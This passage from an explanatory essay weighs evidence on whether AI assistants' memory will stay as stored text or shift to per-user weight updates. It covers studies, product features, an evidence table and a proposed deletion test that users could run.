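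Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best way of keeping transcripts raised this to 49.4%, a bigger gain than any training method produced alone. The best combination, transcripts with reinforcement learning, reached 51.6%, so transcripts alone achieved about 90% of that improvement. Adding self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback, to the transcripts helped in some cases and hurt in others.

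With transcripts in its context, the agent looked up less information and finished sooner, but it often failed to inspect the current task or check its answer. Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points, but it also restored some of this checking, and the agent still needed fewer lookups. An assistant doing the user's accounts with last month's work in its context might assume that this month's spreadsheet has the same columns, and training could teach it to check.

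The study also bears on an objection to external memory from Pathways AI, which argues that much of what skilled workers know is tacit and that even careful interviews with experts fail to get most of it into words. The transcripts helped without anyone having to put lessons into words, because the model could learn from examples of the work itself. This only helps when such a record exists. If the accountant decides that an invoice looks suspicious and never explains why, the transcript records only her decision.

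*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that an agent loses an ability held in text if the notes are missing or no longer fit in the context. The 20-point gain is still real, but this weakness matters more as experience builds up. The longest series in the Apple study had 44 tasks, and a firm's assistant might do that many in a week. After several years, software would have to leave out most of the transcripts or condense them, and could lose important details either way. An adapter takes up no space in the context, but it too would have to retain thousands of lessons without forgetting the early ones.

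Mirtaheri and colleagues cite other comparisons with different results. In one, updating the weights beat in-context learning at following instructions under adversarial conditions. In another, the better target for improvement depended on the subject. Their own study used a small model and tasks that software could grade. A larger model might make better use of its transcripts, while reinforcement learning would be harder in accounting, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

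For personal facts, the results favour text, because a system can update stored text and tell when a fact is missing from it. For skills, text gives the larger gain over a few dozen tasks, and training can add to that gain. This supports combining the two routes, as Dorovatas and colleagues propose. The two routes may also help each other. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan suggests that a model that can tell from its context which task it is doing could make more targeted changes to its weights, and so forget less.

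## Which observations would tell the three views apart

If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google started updating weights for each user as well as storing text, the vegetarian user might notice only that her assistant had improved. So outsiders need observations that are much more likely on one of the three views than on another. The commitment view is that the companies have settled on text as the way their systems will keep learning. The personalisation view is that they have chosen text for details about users and may handle skills differently. The stepping-stone view is that text is a stage on the way to updating the weights.

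### What printouts and summaries can miss

Khemani sometimes had to retry or change the thinking mode before ChatGPT printed its hidden profile, and he had no complete copy to compare with the result. Printing the profile several times can expose passages that the model makes up, because they will probably differ each time, but not a section that it always leaves out.

The memory summary that ChatGPT shows its users leaves out some of the profile it is based on, which is itself a summary. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian but eats oysters, the profile might include both facts and the summary she sees only the first. OpenAI warns that the list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete.

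Claude is easier to check. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that users can view the memory in their settings "exactly how Claude sees it" and can also ask Claude to write it out word for word. Users can compare the two versions, but both contain only text.

Finding text does not prove that a product stores nothing else. Khemani's investigations do not rule out a hidden database that stores chats as lists of numbers so that they can be searched. An adapter would be even harder to find, because it never appears in the context. A European user might learn more by requesting her data under the GDPR. An adapter trained only on her chats would arguably be personal data, so a full reply should mention it.

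### Two meanings of "dreaming"

Product announcements can mislead too, because companies use the same words for different processes. When ChatGPT "dreams", a background process rewrites stored text about the user. Anthropic's dreaming, introduced for developers in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), also works on text. According to The Decoder, it reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store, leaving the old one intact.

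In Google's sleep framework, dreaming involves fine-tuning the model on texts it has written, which changes its weights. The word "sleep" is also ambiguous. Behrouz and colleagues cite an earlier method called sleep-time compute, which summarises past context for the user's next session instead of training the model.

The word "learn" is no clearer. OpenAI says that dreaming lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", which would describe fine-tuning equally well. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* offers people who have spent months "teaching another AI how you work" a way to transfer the results with one copy and paste, which is possible only because the results are text. A claim that an assistant "learns from your chats" is therefore weak evidence for any of the three views unless the company explains whether the chats change a file or the weights.

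### Adapters from a large developer

A company committed to text memory would have little reason to train adapters, or separate weights, for its customers. If the stepping-stone view is right, adapters should appear, probably for businesses first. A business adapter would also be consistent with the personalisation view, because learning a team's working methods is different from remembering one person's diet.

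Microsoft already trains models on individual organisations' own data through Copilot Tuning, a feature of its office assistant. Its documentation describes this as going "beyond retention and retrieval". The models handle tasks such as summarising documents and editing for style. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, gives September 2026 for the public preview of the updated service and December for general availability.

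With Copilot Tuning, a customer chooses to train a model for a particular task. Microsoft demonstrated something closer to continual learning in June 2026. Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a system that can update an organisation's agent using feedback from its users. Bersin, a human resources industry analyst, contrasts the system with retrieval but does not explain which weights change or how often.

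OpenAI is moving in the opposite direction by phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train their own versions of its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company notified developers on 7 May 2026, and a developer quoted the notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, after which nobody can. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

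This fits Altman's ideal of a model whose weights never change for individual customers. It is only modest evidence that OpenAI is committed to that ideal, because the company may just want to save money, as the developer who posted the notice suspected. Customers also had to run this training themselves, so its closure is weak evidence about whether OpenAI might update weights automatically inside ChatGPT.

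An adapter for an individual consumer would be more informative than one for a business, because it would count against both the commitment view and the personalisation view.

### Written lessons for agents

If the companies are committed to text, we would expect them to use it to teach skills as well as to record personal facts. Anthropic does this for agents. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files that several agents can share. A log shows which session each memory came from, and developers can restore earlier versions. The dreaming process looks for recurring errors and for methods that worked. If a firm's accounting agent kept missing duplicate invoices, the process might add a memory telling it to compare amounts across dates.

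These files are about how to do a job, which is evidence against the personalisation view, at least for Anthropic. They do little to separate the other two views, because Anthropic could later train a model on them.

If each new model got more out of its notes, developers would have less need to update weights after release, which would favour the commitment view. Qubit reports a comparison from Anthropic's experiments with the game Pokémon Red. In about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accumulated 413 files of notes and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files, with less than a twentieth as much text, and won four badges. But Fable 5 is a stronger model overall, so better notes may explain only part of the difference.

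### Exporting memory to a rival

Claude and Gemini both let users import memories from another assistant. The user pastes a prepared prompt into her old assistant and copies the answer into the new one. Anthropic's prompt asks for every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and asks the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, though it may get this wrong. Gemini can also import whole chat histories, in compressed files of up to 5 GB each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

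Being able to export text barely helps to choose between the views, because under all three the products store text today. The user could learn more by copying everything in her Claude memory into a second Claude account and comparing the two. If the new account served her equally well, she would have no evidence of anything stored beyond the text. If it served her worse, the first account might have an adapter that the second lacks. Some text might also have failed to transfer, since Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work.

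### Safety documents, terms and research

Developers publish the results of a model's safety tests in documents called system cards. If a company reported in one that it had retested a model because its weights had changed since release, this would be strong evidence against a commitment to text. Updates to the weights that all users share would be compatible with the personalisation view, whereas separate updates for each user would favour the stepping-stone view. A company might also repeat the tests because it had added a new text memory, since notes can make an agent less safe.

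If each user's model had its own weights, a developer might have to test a sample of those models, or limit how far each could change from the tested version. A safety document describing either practice would be strong evidence that the weights aren't fixed.

Terms of service are weaker evidence, because companies often reserve rights they don't use. Instructions for deleting trained weights are more informative, because a company is unlikely to write them unless it has such weights. Microsoft, for example, says in its guide for Copilot administrators that deleting a tuned agent also deletes its fine-tuned model and the saved copy of the training data.

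Research papers become much stronger evidence when a company uses the method in a product. A Search Engine Journal writer will regard Google's sleep framework as only a research direction if no Google model announcement mentions continual learning in production or updates between releases within about 18 months, or by around spring 2028. The writer would also stop expecting frequent updates if one sleep cycle cost about as much as a full training run.

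The table rates each observation by how likely it would be on each view. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Observation | Commitment view | Personalisation view | Stepping-stone view | What it would show | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter for one consumer | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely in time | Strong evidence for the stepping-stone view | None announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as far as outsiders know |
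| An adapter for an organisation | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Moderate evidence against commitment by that developer | Microsoft and Google let businesses train models; OpenAI is closing its self-serve service |
| Written lessons that teach agents a job | Very likely | Possible | Likely | Some evidence against the personalisation view | Anthropic offers this |
| Personalisation that survives deletion of all text | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible once updates for each user begin | Strong evidence for the stepping-stone view, if no text remains | No confirmed case known |
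| Memory that users can export as text | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Almost nothing | Claude and Gemini accept memories from rivals |
| Safety tests repeated after weight changes between releases | Very unlikely | Possible for shared weights | Likely | Strong evidence against commitment | Cursor tests its frequent updates; no comparable system card known from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
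| Terms that permit training for each user | Possible | Possible | Likely | Weak evidence for the stepping-stone view | Consumer terms allow model improvement in general |
| Google's sleep method in a product | Very unlikely | Possible for shared weights | Likely | Strong evidence against commitment by Google | Research only |

### A test that users could run

One observation in the table doesn't depend on a company's announcements. A user can delete everything an assistant has stored about her and check whether it still treats her differently from a stranger. For ChatGPT, the test could work like this:

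1. The user writes 50 prompts whose answers should depend on her details but that don't mention them, such as requests for dinner ideas.
2. She deletes the memory summary, saved memories, all chats (including archived ones), stored files and custom instructions. She also disconnects apps such as Gmail.
3. She leaves the account unused for more than 30 days, because OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for that long.
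4. She turns memory back on, in case ChatGPT would load an adapter only with that setting on. She then opens a new account with the same name and plan.
5. She enters the same prompts in both accounts, using temporary chats with personalisation on. These chats can draw on existing memories but don't create new ones.
6. Someone who doesn't know which account produced which answer counts the replies that suggest only vegetarian meals.

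The new account matters because OpenAI may have used her old chats to train the weights all users share, and any effect of that training would reach both accounts equally.

Answers also vary by chance. If 5 of the new account's 50 replies were entirely vegetarian, 7 from the old account could easily be luck, but 20 would be hard to explain that way.

Even a large difference could have other causes. ChatGPT can use the name on an account, so the names should match. OpenAI also keeps some safety-related context for rare, high-risk situations, and turning off memory does not stop its use. ChatGPT's context can also include the account's age, so a new account differs from an old one even when neither has memories. OpenAI might also have failed to delete some text.

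Customised weights can outlast the text used to train them. In a test version of its programming assistant for businesses, GitHub trained adapters for individual organisations and then removed the temporary training data, and the adapters continued to supply suggestions. But a company could also delete a user's adapter along with her memories, much as Microsoft deletes a tuned model with its agent, so finding no difference would not prove that an adapter had never existed. We should also expect to find no difference today on all three views, since even on the stepping-stone view the companies may not have started updating weights for each user.

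A research team could avoid many of these problems by opening 100 accounts on the same day and choosing half at random. Over several months, the team would mention an invented diet in chats on those accounts and hold similar chats without it on the others, then delete everything from all 100. The accounts would be the same age, and the diet would not reflect anything true about their users. If the first group still received more suggestions that suited the diet, the team would know that something had survived the deletion, but would still have to find out whether it was stored text or a change to the model's weights.
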